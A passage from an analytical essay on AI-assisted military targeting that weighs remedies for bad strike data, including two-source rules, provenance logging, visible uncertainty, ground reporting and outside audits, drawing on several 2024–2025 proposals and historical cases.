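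These differences suggest combining the remedies. A force could apply a two-source rule to every strike and send a ground team to a random sample, including strikes with no complaint, to measure the errors the rule misses. Auditors from outside the chain of command could choose the sample, so that the people who made the claims don't decide which ones to check.

### Keeping provenance and uncertainty in the data

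Errors are much easier to correct if the record includes its provenance, meaning where the information came from and what has happened to it since. Without that information, later historians credited the 84 tanks of 8 July 1943 to specialised tank-hunting squadrons, which had reported hits but no burning tanks. The air corps had reported the total for all its aircraft, and Toeppel found the mistake only by going back to the original report. A developer comparing weapons would need the same information, and would also need to know whether the pilot saw the target or inferred it.

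Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) proposes putting such requirements into defence contracts. Suppliers would have to document the sources of their training data and every decision about what to include, and keep tamper-proof logs of sensor data. Testers could block a system instead of only advising against it. Operators would see the margin of error on a program's confidence score, for example 92 percent plus or minus 15 points, and the age of the underlying data.

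The article responds to the objection that this would slow armies down by arguing that a rushed system that kills allied soldiers would halt operations for months. It concedes that good test data are expensive and slow to build. Its main historical example is weak evidence for the argument about data. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members, but the inquiry blamed the identification logic, procedures and equipment, not training data.

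The proposed records would help with some of the errors in the seven cases, for instance by showing that a "human" label was really a quick confirmation of a program's own score. But they show who wrote a label, not whether it is right. At Minab, staff ignored a warning already in the database that its information was old. An error range that developers calculate from wrong records will also be too narrow, because the program's output matches those records.

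Pfaff instead proposes a single digital object for each person, place or thing, which would collect information from every level of command. This would have put the 2019 note about the Minab site next to the target entry. He also wants systems to keep uncertainty visible, and warns that AI can distort a staff's judgment if people treat a probability as a certainty. Linking everything is risky because all the other data would depend on slow-changing reference data, which he calls foundational, and a wrong entry there would reach more users than it does now. His feedback loops would also need checked results, but Israeli officers say their army stopped checking whether its strikes on junior militants had killed the right man.

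Armies need people on the ground to check the results of strikes. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, argues that the US military should train its personnel to write structured reports on what they see and feed them directly into its AI systems. He is mainly concerned with understanding local societies, but armies could also use the reports to test strike records. One of his reasons is that AI-generated fakes are making online sources less reliable. That is also a problem for groups such as Airwars, which learn of many civilian deaths through social media.

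Krohley acknowledges that the units responsible for understanding civilians had only a fraction of the resources of the main intelligence branches. The Pentagon has since cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, so his plan would start from very little. Reports from people on the ground can also be wrong. Khan and Gopal thought an informant had probably caused the strike on Basim Razzo's house in Mosul.

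Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, doubts that better data can solve the problem. She argues that training data will never be perfect, and that even a low error rate puts thousands of civilians at risk when software proposes targets at an unprecedented rate. She is right about scale, but human records were often badly wrong without any software, so imperfect data alone is not a reason to prefer the old methods. Her stronger objection concerns secrecy. Armed forces often refuse to disclose their training data on national security grounds, which she says makes any outside oversight futile. Even a perfect chain of custody would not help outside reviewers if only the supplier and the army could see it.

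Some outside checks are possible despite secrecy. An armed force could publish its definitions, the share of labels checked and the share changed, without releasing any images. Ukraine's ministry already announces how many strikes it confirms each month, and could add how many it rejects. Auditors with security clearances could also check a sample of the labels. None of the armed forces in the seven cases appears to have announced such an audit.
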